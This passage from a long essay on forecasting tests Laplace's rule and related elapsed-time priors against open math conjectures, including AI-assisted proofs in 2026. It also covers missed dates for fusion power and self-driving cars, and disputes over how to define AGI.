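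P versus NP is still open in December 2026, but one miss is only weak evidence against a forecast of 50%. At the end of 2010, Laplace's rule, counting from 1971, would have given a 26% chance of a solution by the end of 2024, and the 117-year half-life would have given 8%. The three forecasts gave probabilities of 50%, 74% and 92% to the actual outcome, no solution, so the outcome favors the most pessimistic forecast over the most optimistic by less than two to one.

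The choice of starting moment causes trouble here too. Regan first heard of P versus NP in 1979, when the problem was eight years old, and on Gott's reasoning should then have been 75% confident of a solution by 2003. Lipton heard of it within months of Cook's paper, so by the same reasoning he should have expected a solution almost immediately. Neither came across the problem at a random moment, because people who follow a field hear of its problems early.

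### The conjectures nobody remembers

All these lists contain only conjectures that people remember, which Bergal says may bias them in several ways. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually solved it, which would make old problems look easier than they were. They may also remember very recent solutions better. And a conjecture may become notable because it was unusually hard, so the listed conjectures may stay open longer than conjectures in general.

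The last of these matters most for the dispute over Laplace's rule. Imagine that mathematicians pose 100 questions in the same year and answer 80 of them within a decade. The 80 answers become ordinary theorems, and few people call the questions conjectures. The other 20 become famous because they remain unsolved. Someone who later compiles a list of famous conjectures finds only these 20, dates each from the year it was posed, and records no solutions in the first ten years, although mathematicians solved 80% of the original questions in that time. The list leaves out the many early solutions that Laplace's rule predicts, so the rule seems to be wrong.

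Hisano and Sornette's sample leaves out many open questions. Left to Solve, a website that assigns open problems to AI agents, lists 57,410 problems, about 400 times as many as the sample contains, and most of them will never have a Wikipedia page.

The exponential fit is good evidence about famous conjectures but poor evidence about mathematical questions in general. AGI was already a famous unmet goal when most people started asking about it, so the fair comparison is with conjectures that were famous and still open on a particular date, followed from then on. This also removes the bias toward remembering solved problems, because whoever compiles the list doesn't yet know which problems will be solved.

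### Sempere's 206 open problems

Nuño Sempere, who had defended Laplace's rule against Davidson, set up such a test with 206 conjectures, each with an exact or approximate year of origin. He took them from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems as of 1 November 2022, leaving out most conjectures about primes and any problem without a full page or a substantial section of its own on Wikipedia. He deposited the data with the Internet Archive in November 2022 as *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival*, and announced the test in January 2023 in *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs*, on the blog Measure is unceasing.

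Laplace's rule gives each conjecture a chance of falling within three, five or ten years. Sempere's code, *Calculating the Laplace probability for unsolved mathematical conjectures*, simulates the total 10,000 times. The same totals are easy to work out for a constant rate with a half-life of 117 years:

| Solved within | Laplace, average | Laplace, 90% interval | Half-life of 117 years, average | Half-life of 117 years, 90% interval |
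|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10.7 | 6 to 16 | 3.6 | 1 to 7 |
| 5 years | 17.2 | 11 to 24 | 6.0 | 2 to 10 |
| 10 years | 31.2 | 23 to 40 | 11.8 | 7 to 18 |

In principle, this is a much better test than P versus NP. The rules' predictions for the number of solutions differ by a factor of almost three, and their intervals no longer overlap from the fifth year. Sempere planned to count the solutions after three, five and ten years, and to become more skeptical of using Laplace's rule in arbitrary fields if the total fell outside the 99% interval. The three-year count was due by early 2026, but Sempere does not seem to have published it.

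A count by the mathematician Christina Pagel gives a rough idea of what it might have shown. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) used Wikipedia's page to count the famous problems mathematicians solved each year, and found about three a year from 2015 to 2025. Three years at that pace make nine, which is close to the middle of Laplace's interval and just above the other interval. But Pagel counted from the whole page, while Sempere had dropped many of its problems, so the total for the 206 was probably lower. A total of six or seven would have fitted both rules.

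### The proofs of 2026

Pagel counts 13 famous problems solved in 2026, all with the help of AI. None of the solutions from the previous eleven years mentioned AI. If problems were still solved independently of one another at a rate of three a year, a year with 13 or more solutions would occur about once in 60,000 years.

The solved problems varied widely in age. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, which had been open for 80 years. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's AI model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old statement about the distribution of prime numbers. Romero (2026) notes in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. Answers to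 two more questions followed within a few days. One, from the late 1960s, was about how fast a computer can multiply grids of numbers. The other, from the late 1970s, was a simpler relative of P versus NP. Herbst (2026) describes that week in *167 Years, Then a Week*.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 can't help anyone choose between Laplace's rule, under which a conjecture's chance of being settled falls with age, and the constant rate. The hypothesis had been open for 166 years at the end of 2025, and its chance for 2026 was 1 in 168 under Laplace's rule and 1 in 169 under the constant rate. The proof was unlikely under both, but an event this unlikely is bound to occur among hundreds of conjectures, so it isn't strong evidence against elapsed-time priors.

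Neither rule allowed for so many solutions at once. The yearly chance of being solved rose for nearly every problem because they all depend on the ability of whoever is trying to solve them. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), the news in the middle of 2025 was that AI systems had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. A forecaster who had followed those results had reason to raise the yearly chance she gave to every conjecture on the list.

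This is a problem for Sempere's test that no choice of list could have prevented. His simulation assumes that whether one conjecture is solved is independent of whether the others are. Suppose instead that about 5 of the 206 conjectures are solved in nine out of ten three-year periods, and about 62 are solved in the tenth, when a new method arrives. The average is still 10.7, so Laplace's probabilities could be right for every conjecture. But the total would usually be below the interval of 6 to 16, and occasionally far above it. When outcomes are this correlated, following 206 conjectures for three years provides closer to one independent observation than to 206.

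The five-year count is due in late 2027, and Laplace's rule gives a range of 11 to 24 solutions. A total in that range would not be strong evidence for the rule, because three slow years followed by a burst could easily produce one, while the rule predicts that the yearly number of solutions will fall slightly as the remaining problems age.

A release by OpenAI in October 2026 shows how large the burst was. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published papers on 372 of them. It had fully solved 63% of those 372, which is about 234 solutions, or 6% of the 4,000 problems. OpenAI later withdrew three of the proofs. At 0.59% a year, 4,000 conjectures would yield about 24 solutions a year, so the release contained roughly ten years' worth. Most of the 4,000 problems are less famous than those on Wikipedia's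 list and may be easier, in which case the comparison would overstate the burst. But the release covered 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank as the most important, so a problem's fame did little to reduce its chance of being included.

It is harder to say whether older problems were less likely to be solved. Old problems attract more news coverage, which partly explains why the solutions that made the news were to old problems. A proper test would compare the share of old problems solved with the share of young ones, using a list fixed beforehand. Laplace's rule predicts that a 20-year-old problem is nearly eight times as likely to be solved in a given year as a 167-year-old one, while the constant rate predicts no difference. A shared burst of solutions would raise both shares, so this comparison would still be useful even though the correlation makes the total count unusable.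 Sempere's 206 dated conjectures would be enough for a first attempt, and OpenAI's 4,000 problems would be better if someone dated them.

Partial results gave better warning of a proof than a conjecture's age did. OpenAI's October release included a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Under the Riemann hypothesis (RH), all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2, and earlier proofs had excluded them only from a narrowing sliver at the edge of the strip where they could lie. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who called the October result an intermediate one "that no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". The full proof came six weeks later. A forecaster who updated on the October result should have raised her probability of a proof many times over, while Laplace's rule still gave 0.6% for the coming year.

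For problems that are still open, calendar years are now an even worse unit of measurement than before. If a model has a 6% chance of solving a typical problem in one attempt, a failed attempt is as much evidence of difficulty as about ten ordinary years without a solution. Leech and colleagues estimate that a published result takes, on average, about three hours of the computing behind a ChatGPT Pro subscription, so a model can now fail at a problem ten times in an afternoon. Those ten failures would be weaker evidence than a century without a solution, because attempts by the same model are likely to fail for the same reason, and a stronger model may succeed where all ten failed.

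## Fusion power and self-driving cars after missed dates

Unlike mathematicians, who rarely promise a proof by a given year, people who build fusion reactors and self-driving cars often name dates, and they have missed most of them. A listener can learn more from a missed date than from a year in which nothing happens, because the miss is evidence about both how hard the task is and how reliable the forecaster is. She will be too pessimistic about the technology if she attributes the whole miss to difficulty, and will learn nothing about it if she attributes the whole miss to the forecaster.

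### One miss, then three

Suppose a company's founder promises a working product within five years. A listener thinks the task is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the founder's forecasts equally likely to be sound or over-optimistic, so she gives each of the four combinations a 25% probability. The founder misses the date, then sets and misses two more.

| | Chance of missing a date | Weight at the start | After one miss | After three misses |
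|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, sound founder | 20% | 25% | 9% | 0.6% |
| Hard task, sound founder | 50% | 25% | 21% | 9% |
| Easy task, over-optimistic founder | 70% | 25% | 30% | 26% |
| Hard task, over-optimistic founder | 95% | 25% | 40% | 64% |

She updates the weights by Bayes' rule, as with the easy, hard and impossible problems. One miss raises her probability that the task is hard from 50% to 62%, and her probability that the founder is over-optimistic from 50% to 70%. After three misses, these probabilities are 74% and 90%. The misses raise the second probability more because a sound founder would have allowed for some of the difficulty when choosing the date. Her probability that the founder will meet the next date falls from 41% at the start to 28% after one miss and 16% after three.

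After the third miss, what she learns about the founder also changes her estimate of how hard the task is. The probability that the task is hard rises to 94% if she finds that the founder has a good record on other projects, and falls to 71% if she finds that the founder is late with everything.

It also matters whether the missed dates came from one founder or several. If three unrelated founders miss one date each, the probability that the task is hard is 81% instead of 74%, because three founders are less likely to all be over-optimistic than one is. On these numbers, a kept date is stronger evidence about a founder than a missed one. A kept date raises the chance that the founder is sound from 50% to 79%, while a miss lowers it to 30%.

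If nobody pays for the work, the founder will miss the date in all four cases. Every chance in the second column then becomes 100%, so the miss doesn't change the weights.

### Fusion dates since 1955

Fusion reactors are meant to generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that achieving this would take a couple of decades. According to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, a reporter asked him a couple of years later how much longer it would take, and he answered "Twenty minus two," which kept his original date.

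The reply is consistent only if the forecaster had given the event no chance of happening in the two years that passed without it. Otherwise, her median date should have moved later. Giving those years no chance was probably about right for fusion in the 1950s, but an elapsed-time prior treats a young field very differently. Counting from 1955, the time-invariant rule would have given fusion power a 90% chance of arriving within those eighteen years.

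Forecasters continued to set dates for fusion power. A February 1968 magazine headline read "Power within 30 years", according to Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*. By 1990, American planners hoped for a demonstration plant by 2025 and a commercial one by 2040.

In an old joke, fusion is 30 years away and always will be. Drawing on 60 years in plasma physics, Turchi (2022) writes in *Fusion power's future* that the promised wait has instead grown with the field, from 10 years when research was a decade old to 20 a decade later and 30 a decade after that. A constant hazard rate would produce the joke's fixed wait, while Turchi's growing wait matches Gott's formula.

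The official dates fit Turchi's version surprisingly well. If the count starts in 1955, Gott's formula gives a median date of 1997 for a forecast made in 1976, when the American government's main plan aimed at 1998. For a forecast made in 1990, it gives 2025, the same year the planners chose. Two matches are weak evidence, and starting the count in 1951 would make the formula's dates four years later. The planners also had reasons for their dates that were unrelated to the age of the field.

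### Money that nobody spent

The 1976 plan came from the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). Its writers didn't offer a single date. ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) set out five funding paths, called Logics, and a date for a demonstration reactor under each:

| Logic | Funding | Demonstration reactor |
|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary level | Possibly never |
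| II | Moderate growth; new projects wait for money | Early 21st century |
| III | Ample but limited | 1998 |
| IV | Money a secondary concern | Early to mid-1990s |
| V | All reasonable requests met at once | Around 1990 |

ERDA estimated that the work from 1978 to the first demonstration reactor would cost about $15 billion in 1978 dollars. The whole American program, including earlier work, would cost about $36 billion in 1990 dollars. By 1990 the country had spent only about $11 billion of that, as the energy crisis had eased and the program had become less urgent.

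No demonstration reactor ran in 1998, but the government never followed Logic III, so nobody found out whether the plan's funding would have been enough. The planners of 1990 still thought a total of $29 billion would be enough if other countries shared more of the work, so their cost estimate had not grown even though their date had moved by more than twenty years. They also made the new date depend on rising budgets, and in 1996 Congress cut fusion funding by about a third.

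In 1976, a listener who wanted a date therefore had to forecast what Congress would fund as well as how the physics would go. If she gave Logics III, IV and V a combined chance of 30%, her chance of a demonstration reactor by 2000 could be at most about 30%, however much she trusted the engineers. Her forecast would have changed little when 1998 passed without a reactor, while someone who had read only the date would have concluded that fusion was much harder than expected.

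Lack of funding can be used to excuse any missed date, so it helps to check whether the forecaster made the date conditional on funding beforehand. ERDA did, but Bhabha's forecast and the 1968 forecast, as reported, included no such condition. Those two misses count in full against the forecasters. They count somewhat less against fusion because, as the table notes, a confident date given early in a field's development is more likely to come from an optimist.

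ITER is an international test reactor under construction in southern France. When its seven partners signed their agreement in 2006, they expected it to produce its first plasma (the hot gas in which fusion happens) in 2016. They later moved this date to 2025. The schedule that ITER's managers presented in 2024 puts the start of research in 2034 and full operation with fusion fuel in 2039. The partners had paid for the work, so a lack of money doesn't explain the missed dates. Many of the delays came from building and assembling enormous parts to fine tolerances, so they are stronger evidence that fusion engineering is hard than that the plasma won't behave as intended.

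### Ignition and the current machines

In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a fuel capsule after hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light. The laboratory had originally aimed to do this by 2012. An elapsed-time rule counts only the arrival of a power plant, so it treats the ten years after 2012 as ten more failures, and the 2022 result doesn't change its forecast. Someone following the research could drop the hypothesis that no laboratory experiment would ever release more fusion energy than it took in.

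However, she shouldn't infer much about power plants. The lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver those two megajoules. A plant would need far more efficient lasers that fire several times a second. Most companies are instead trying to confine plasma with magnets.

The leading company on that route is Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building a reactor called SPARC in Massachusetts. In 2021 it expected SPARC to produce net energy by 2025. Trabish (2026) reports in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* that the reactor was about 80% complete in August 2026 and that experts disagree about how soon fusion could become a business. The company plans a power plant in Virginia for the early 2030s. It argues in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) that SPARC will be the second machine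 in the world to release more fusion energy than it takes in.

Helion, a company in Washington state, has set the most ambitious dates. It said that its Polaris prototype would demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024, and that its first power plant, Orion, would supply Microsoft in 2028. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that the company had since weakened both goals. Polaris's goal is now "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which it can meet by converting some fusion energy into electricity, even if it uses more than it makes. Orion is to "begin initial operations in 2028", and an executive has ruled out full power that year.

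Helion has raised $1.5 billion since 2013, so lack of money doesn't excuse its missed 2024 target. If it meets the softer goals, it deserves less credit than it would have for meeting the old ones, because an over-optimistic company could meet the softer ones too.

There is also direct evidence of the difficulty, so the listener doesn't have to infer it from missed dates. Neuhauser describes two physics papers from 2026. In one, Timothée Nicolas concluded that a reactor like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. In the other, Karl Lackner argued that the fuel ions in a power plant probably can't stay much hotter than the surrounding electrons, as Helion's design requires. Helion replies that it can recover electrical energy much more efficiently than past machines did, and before the ions cool. Polaris could settle much of this by producing net electricity,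 so the change to its goal is more worrying than the delay.

ITER's recent assembly work has gone better. The team installed the sixth of nine modules of its tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic chamber, in July 2026, almost six months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that the seventh followed on 25 and 26 November and that the last two are due by the second quarter of 2027. This progress is good evidence that the 2024 schedule is sounder than earlier ones, at least for assembly. It is weaker evidence about 2034, since the team still has to weld the chamber shut and get the whole machine working. ITER is also an experiment that will never supply a grid, and a power plant based on its results would come later still.

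### Promises of driverless cars

Self-driving companies made most of their famous promises in a few years, with plenty of money behind them.

| Date | Who | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Chris Urmson, Google | Cars good enough within about 4½ years that his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a licence | Not met |
| December 2015 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Complete autonomy in about two years | Not met |
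| August 2016 | Ford | Taxis without steering wheels in 2021 | Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| October 2016 | Musk | A drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 with nobody touching the controls | Not met |
| November 2017 | General Motors | Driverless taxis in large cities in 2019 | Postponed in 2019 |
| March 2018 | Waymo, Google's sister company | Up to 20,000 new cars, enough for a million trips a day, by about 2022 | About 1,500 cars in May 2025 |
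| April 2019 | Musk | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020 |

The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a longer list, of 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, finds that 18 of them have come due and that none has come true, even late.

How much a listener should learn about the task from 18 misses depends on how independent the forecasts were. If she treats them as coming from 18 unrelated forecasters, the numbers in the founder example give odds of more than 5,000 to 1 that the task is hard, but if she treats them as one forecast that 18 people repeated, she should be only 62% sure. The executives watched the same demonstrations and competed for the same investors, so treating their forecasts as one is probably much closer to the truth. Their misses are still good evidence that confident dates were easy to give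 in 2017.

The missed dates didn't show that driverless taxis were far away. In October 2020 Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in a limited area of the Phoenix suburbs. Cruise, owned by General Motors, followed in San Francisco. General Motors suspended that service in late 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and closed Cruise a year later.

Waymo kept expanding its driverless service. It operated in 14 cities in September 2026, up from five at the start of the year (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October, it added nearly 250 square miles to its territory within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 51,000 a day, according to state data (Hubbard,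 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

This is a real transport service, and still a small fraction of the million trips a day that Waymo talked about in 2018.

The safety record looks good, though the best-known figures come from Waymo itself. Its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. But Brooks notes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Waymo took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

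Dates announced by Tesla and Waymo now deserve different levels of trust. In 2025 Waymo promised service in Austin and Atlanta and delivered both. That October Musk promised 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year, and in November he reduced this to doubling a fleet of about 30. He also wanted service in six more metropolitan areas by the end of the year, and Tesla reached none of them. Anyone who applied the same discount to the whole industry would trust Waymo's next date too little and Tesla's too much. Waymo's better record is partly due to more modest promises. It now promises service in a few named cities in the coming year, whereas in 2018 it promised a fleet of 20,000.

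### A sceptic's scorecard

Brooks published his own dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. Many readers thought them far too pessimistic. He said that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service before 2021, even one with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours. He also said that fewer than ten cities would have one before 2025, and fewer than fifty before 2028. His predictions have held up much better than the executives' dates, and Brooks thinks he was, if anything, a little too optimistic.

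However, the form of Brooks's predictions makes his record look better than it is. For 18 of the 19 dates in his table on cars, he predicted only that something would not happen before then. Such a prediction can fail only if the event comes early. "Not before 2028" will be correct whether fifty cities have driverless taxis in 2029 or never have them. It fixes the survival function at one date and leaves the rest of the distribution unspecified. For example, Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so he was right, but anyone who had planned for 30% in 2027 would have been badly wrong.

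Only one of his predictions in the table is that something *would* happen by a given date. He expected some major city to have banned human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and he now says this prediction is "in grave danger".

Brooks's hardest case is his prediction that no driverless taxi service would pick people up and drop them off wherever they like before 2032. By the start of 2025, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that, in his words, "looks and feels like this". He doesn't count it because, he argues, executives had promised cars that drive themselves, and Waymo's cars ask remote workers for help when they get stuck. He says people believe this happens every few miles. When a power cut darkened much of San Francisco in December 2025, the cars blocked intersections because they sent so many requests for help at dead traffic lights. Brooks, who took two dozen Waymo rides that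 year, also complains that the car chooses where to pick him up.

These are fair points about what Waymo has built. But in August 2026 Brooks relaxed the standard for his fifty-city prediction to include services with remote helpers. If he did the same for San Francisco, the awkward pick-up points would be the only reason left not to count that prediction as a clear miss.

Brooks also declared the fifty-city prediction correct more than a year early, arguing that Waymo couldn't go from ten cities to fifty in 2027. Within weeks it had 14. Waymo will have about 32 cities by the end of 2027 if it keeps adding them as fast as it did between January and September 2026, or more than 100 if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate as in that period. Expansion into new cities takes permits, depots and cars, so the lower figure is more likely and Brooks will probably be right, although he was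 too quick to call the prediction settled.

### What a clock alone would have said

The time-invariant rule can be run on both technologies, counting fusion from 1955 and self-driving cars from 2009, when Google started its project.

| Forecast made | Event | Chance under the rule | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Fusion power by 1975 | 90% | No |
| 1968 | Fusion power by 1998 | 70% | No |
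| 1976 | Fusion demonstration plant by 1998 | 51% | No |
| 1990 | Fusion demonstration plant by 2025 | 50% | No |
| End of 2015 | Driverless taxi service by the end of 2017 | 22% | No |
| End of 2015 | Driverless taxi service by the end of 2020 | 42% | Yes, near Phoenix |
| End of 2017 | Driverless taxi service by the end of 2020 | 25% | Yes, near Phoenix |

For fusion, the rule was as over-optimistic as the experts, and in the 1950s probably more so. Someone who adopted it in 1957 would have given only a 3% chance that fusion power would still not have arrived by the end of 2026. Sevilla and Erdil warned about this error, which occurs when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait. By 1990 the rule's forecasts were reasonable, but only because 35 years of failure had corrected them.

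A forecaster using only elapsed time would have done rather well on self-driving cars. At the end of 2015, they would have doubted Musk's two-year prediction but given a limited service a good chance (42%) of arriving by 2020. That figure depends on the starting date. Engineers in Germany had a self-driving van in the 1980s, and counting from 1986 lowers the chance to 14%.

Evidence of progress would have helped more in both cases. In 1997 JET, a European tokamak, produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating, far closer to breaking even than the machines of the 1970s. A forecaster who knew this had reason to think that the physics was advancing while the dates slipped, and that the next step was a bigger machine. She could have followed the construction schedule of that machine, ITER, and would have had no reason to expect a power plant in the 2010s.

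Google reported to California that its test drivers took control of its self-driving cars 0.8 times per thousand miles in 2015 and 0.2 times in 2016. In late 2017 Waymo began running cars with no one in the driver's seat on some public roads near Phoenix. The rule's chance of a service by 2020 fell from 42% to 25% over those two years, but a forecaster who followed the tests should have raised hers. The same evidence gave little support to Musk's promise of a car that could drive anywhere, because Waymo was testing in a small, sunny, carefully mapped area.

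That difference explains much of why self-driving cars have partly arrived and fusion power hasn't. Waymo could limit its service to a few suburbs, keep people on call to help in difficult situations, and still offer rides passengers would pay for. A fusion company can narrow its goal too, as Helion has, but it can't sell power from a reactor that uses more electricity than it makes. When partial versions of a technology are useful, missed dates are therefore weaker evidence against one arriving soon.

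At the end of 2026, the rule gives fusion power a 12% chance of arriving within ten years. Five more years without fusion power would lower the ten-year figure only to 11.6%. SPARC's success or failure at producing net energy should change the forecast much more, since its builders have the money and have nearly finished the machine. For a car that can drive anywhere with no remote help, the rule gives a 36% chance within ten years. The best evidence for improving that estimate would be how often Waymo's cars now need remote help, which Waymo doesn't publish.

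## Shifting definitions of AGI and the evidence from its non-arrival

Self-driving cars have not arrived by Brooks's standard, even though Waymo's passengers already ride with nobody at the wheel. Whether AGI has arrived depends even more on the definition. The conditioning rule S(t)/S(s) assumes that the forecaster can tell at time s whether the event has happened. If people change what they mean by AGI whenever a machine gets close, she will record "not yet" every year, whatever the machines can do.

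### The AI effect

People tend to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, which researchers call the AI effect. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives chess as an example. Chess served as a proxy for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which it mattered much less in arguments about intelligence. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter explains the effect by saying that people redefine "real intelligence" so that only humans have it.

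OpenAI's GPT-4.5 then passed the Turing test in 2025, with little news coverage. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

The latest case comes from mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something people can understand and share, and that the AI proofs of 2026 don't qualify. Many mathematicians regard a formal proof that a computer can check as the gold standard, but De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of such proofs may lead the field to "articulate a new ideal". Critics said much the same about the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976. The objection doesn't make the Riemann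 hypothesis any less true, but anyone who had bet on AI proving it would now face a dispute over what counts as a proof.

VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) points to a different remaining gap, in abilities that Turing's test did not require. People still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results.

### Good reasons to raise the bar

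Some of these changes corrected a bad test. People had treated chess as a proxy for general intelligence because they assumed that anything able to play at Kasparov's level could think about other things too. Deep Blue played at that level and couldn't, so dropping chess as a test didn't change the original target.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make this argument about conversation tests in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. An earlier chatbot, Eugene Goostman, reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. They also cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, though nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about what they saw.

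Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, suggests that an outsider can tell a correction from a moved goalpost by asking who changed the criterion and how they justified it publicly. One good example is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet that are easy for people but hard to solve from memory. When systems began to beat the first version with sheer computing power, its makers openly published a harder second version. Even so, scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

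If an old test for AGI was a poor one, passing it did not amount to AGI, and forecasters can treat the years without AGI as real evidence about when it will arrive. If the definition of AGI changed instead, AGI as originally defined may have arrived during those years.

### What redefinition does to the odds

Suppose the chance of getting this far without AGI was 3% if AGI is easy and 70% if it is hard. (These are roughly the seventy-year figures used earlier.) The absence of AGI then favors the "hard" hypothesis by 70 to 3, or about 23 to 1.

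Now suppose that if AGI had arrived, there is a 50% chance that people would have redefined the term to exclude it. The forecaster can then observe only whether people recognize that AGI has arrived, not whether it actually has. If no AGI has been recognized, either it hasn't arrived or it has and people have redefined the term.

- Easy: 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.5 = 0.515
- Hard: 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85

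The ratio is 0.85/0.515, or about 1.7 to 1. Nearly all the evidence has gone.

| Chance that people redefine a success away | No recognized AGI, if easy | No recognized AGI, if hard | Odds in favor of "hard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 70% | 23 to 1 |
| 5% | 8% | 72% | 9 to 1 |
| 10% | 13% | 73% | 6 to 1 |
| 25% | 27% | 78% | 2.8 to 1 |
| 50% | 52% | 85% | 1.7 to 1 |

Even a small chance of redefinition greatly weakens the evidence from AGI's apparent non-arrival. Under "easy", a real absence is so unlikely that a hidden success soon becomes more probable as the chance of redefinition rises. When that chance is 10%, hidden successes account for more than three-quarters of the 13% probability of apparent non-arrival.

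But the lower odds apply only to someone who relies on the label. If she examines the machines herself and finds that none meets the original definition, she has ruled out the hidden successes and the odds return to 23 to 1. This is easy for most of the record, because nobody now thinks that Deep Blue was AGI. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who gives one of the earliest dates for AGI's arrival: "we got AGI when we started to have language". He means large language models, which he considers general even when they were barely articulate. On that view too, the sixty years to the end of 2016 passed without AGI. With yearly chances of 5% and 0.5%, those years alone favor "hard" by 16 to 1.

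So the AI effect does little harm to the long record. The doubt concerns the last few years.

### The dispute of 2026

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues in San Diego, who argued that current language models already are AGI. In Johnson's account, they begin with what general intelligence doesn't require. It needn't be perfect or master every task, since no individual person could meet either demand. Nor does it have to exceed human ability, or work like a human brain, which is only one kind of cognitive architecture. They then sort the evidence into three tiers:

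1. Basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in the Turing test.
2. Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They find that the best models have reached the first two, and point out that few humans ever reach the third.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied that this redefines AGI. They argued that the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, and that current systems lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and correct their work. They attributed the early AI solutions to Erdős's problems to rapid recombination of known techniques, and noted that some of those problems had stayed open only because they were obscure. The Riemann hypothesis isn't obscure, so that last point can't apply to it. Tests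 can settle their points about reliability and goals, which don't depend on mathematics.

Other replies are harder to turn into a forecast. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities", so AI has reached it in one sense and not in another. *The illusion of AGI or what language models can do without thought*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, objects to judging intelligence by what a system does and describes it as an inner state that makes discernment possible. If AGI means this, no observable event would mark its arrival, and we could learn nothing about it from the time elapsed.

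Chen says that critics confuse general intelligence with superintelligence, and the critics say that Chen's group has weakened the definition of general intelligence.

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord compares approaching AGI to hiking up a mountain into a cloud. The haze thickens gradually, so the hikers can't say exactly when they entered the cloud, though at some point they are clearly inside it and later clearly above it. "Inside the cloud" was a useful idea when they were planning the route, but it becomes much less useful in the haze. Ord thinks AGI is "already getting a bit misty", though he sets his own bar higher than the *Nature* article does. He forecasts the point at which AI changes civilization, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress.

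The comparison seems right, and forecasters can use it to judge when to be careful. Vagueness about what counts as AGI hardly affected the evidence from its non-arrival in 1990, but it matters a great deal for 2026.

### Attempts at a measurable definition

Aguilera Briones compares several published definitions and finds that they give different verdicts on the same systems, those of 2024 and 2025:

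| Definition | What it measures | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Popular claim | Beating an educated adult at many mental tasks | AGI |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Undecided without evidence on jobs |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Depth and breadth of performance, on a ladder | "Emerging AGI", the first rung |
| Psychometric definition by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues | Matching a well-educated adult across ten areas of ability | Not AGI; very weak at storing long-term memories |
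| Chollet's ARC-AGI | How efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks | Not AGI; best 2025 competition entry scored 24% |

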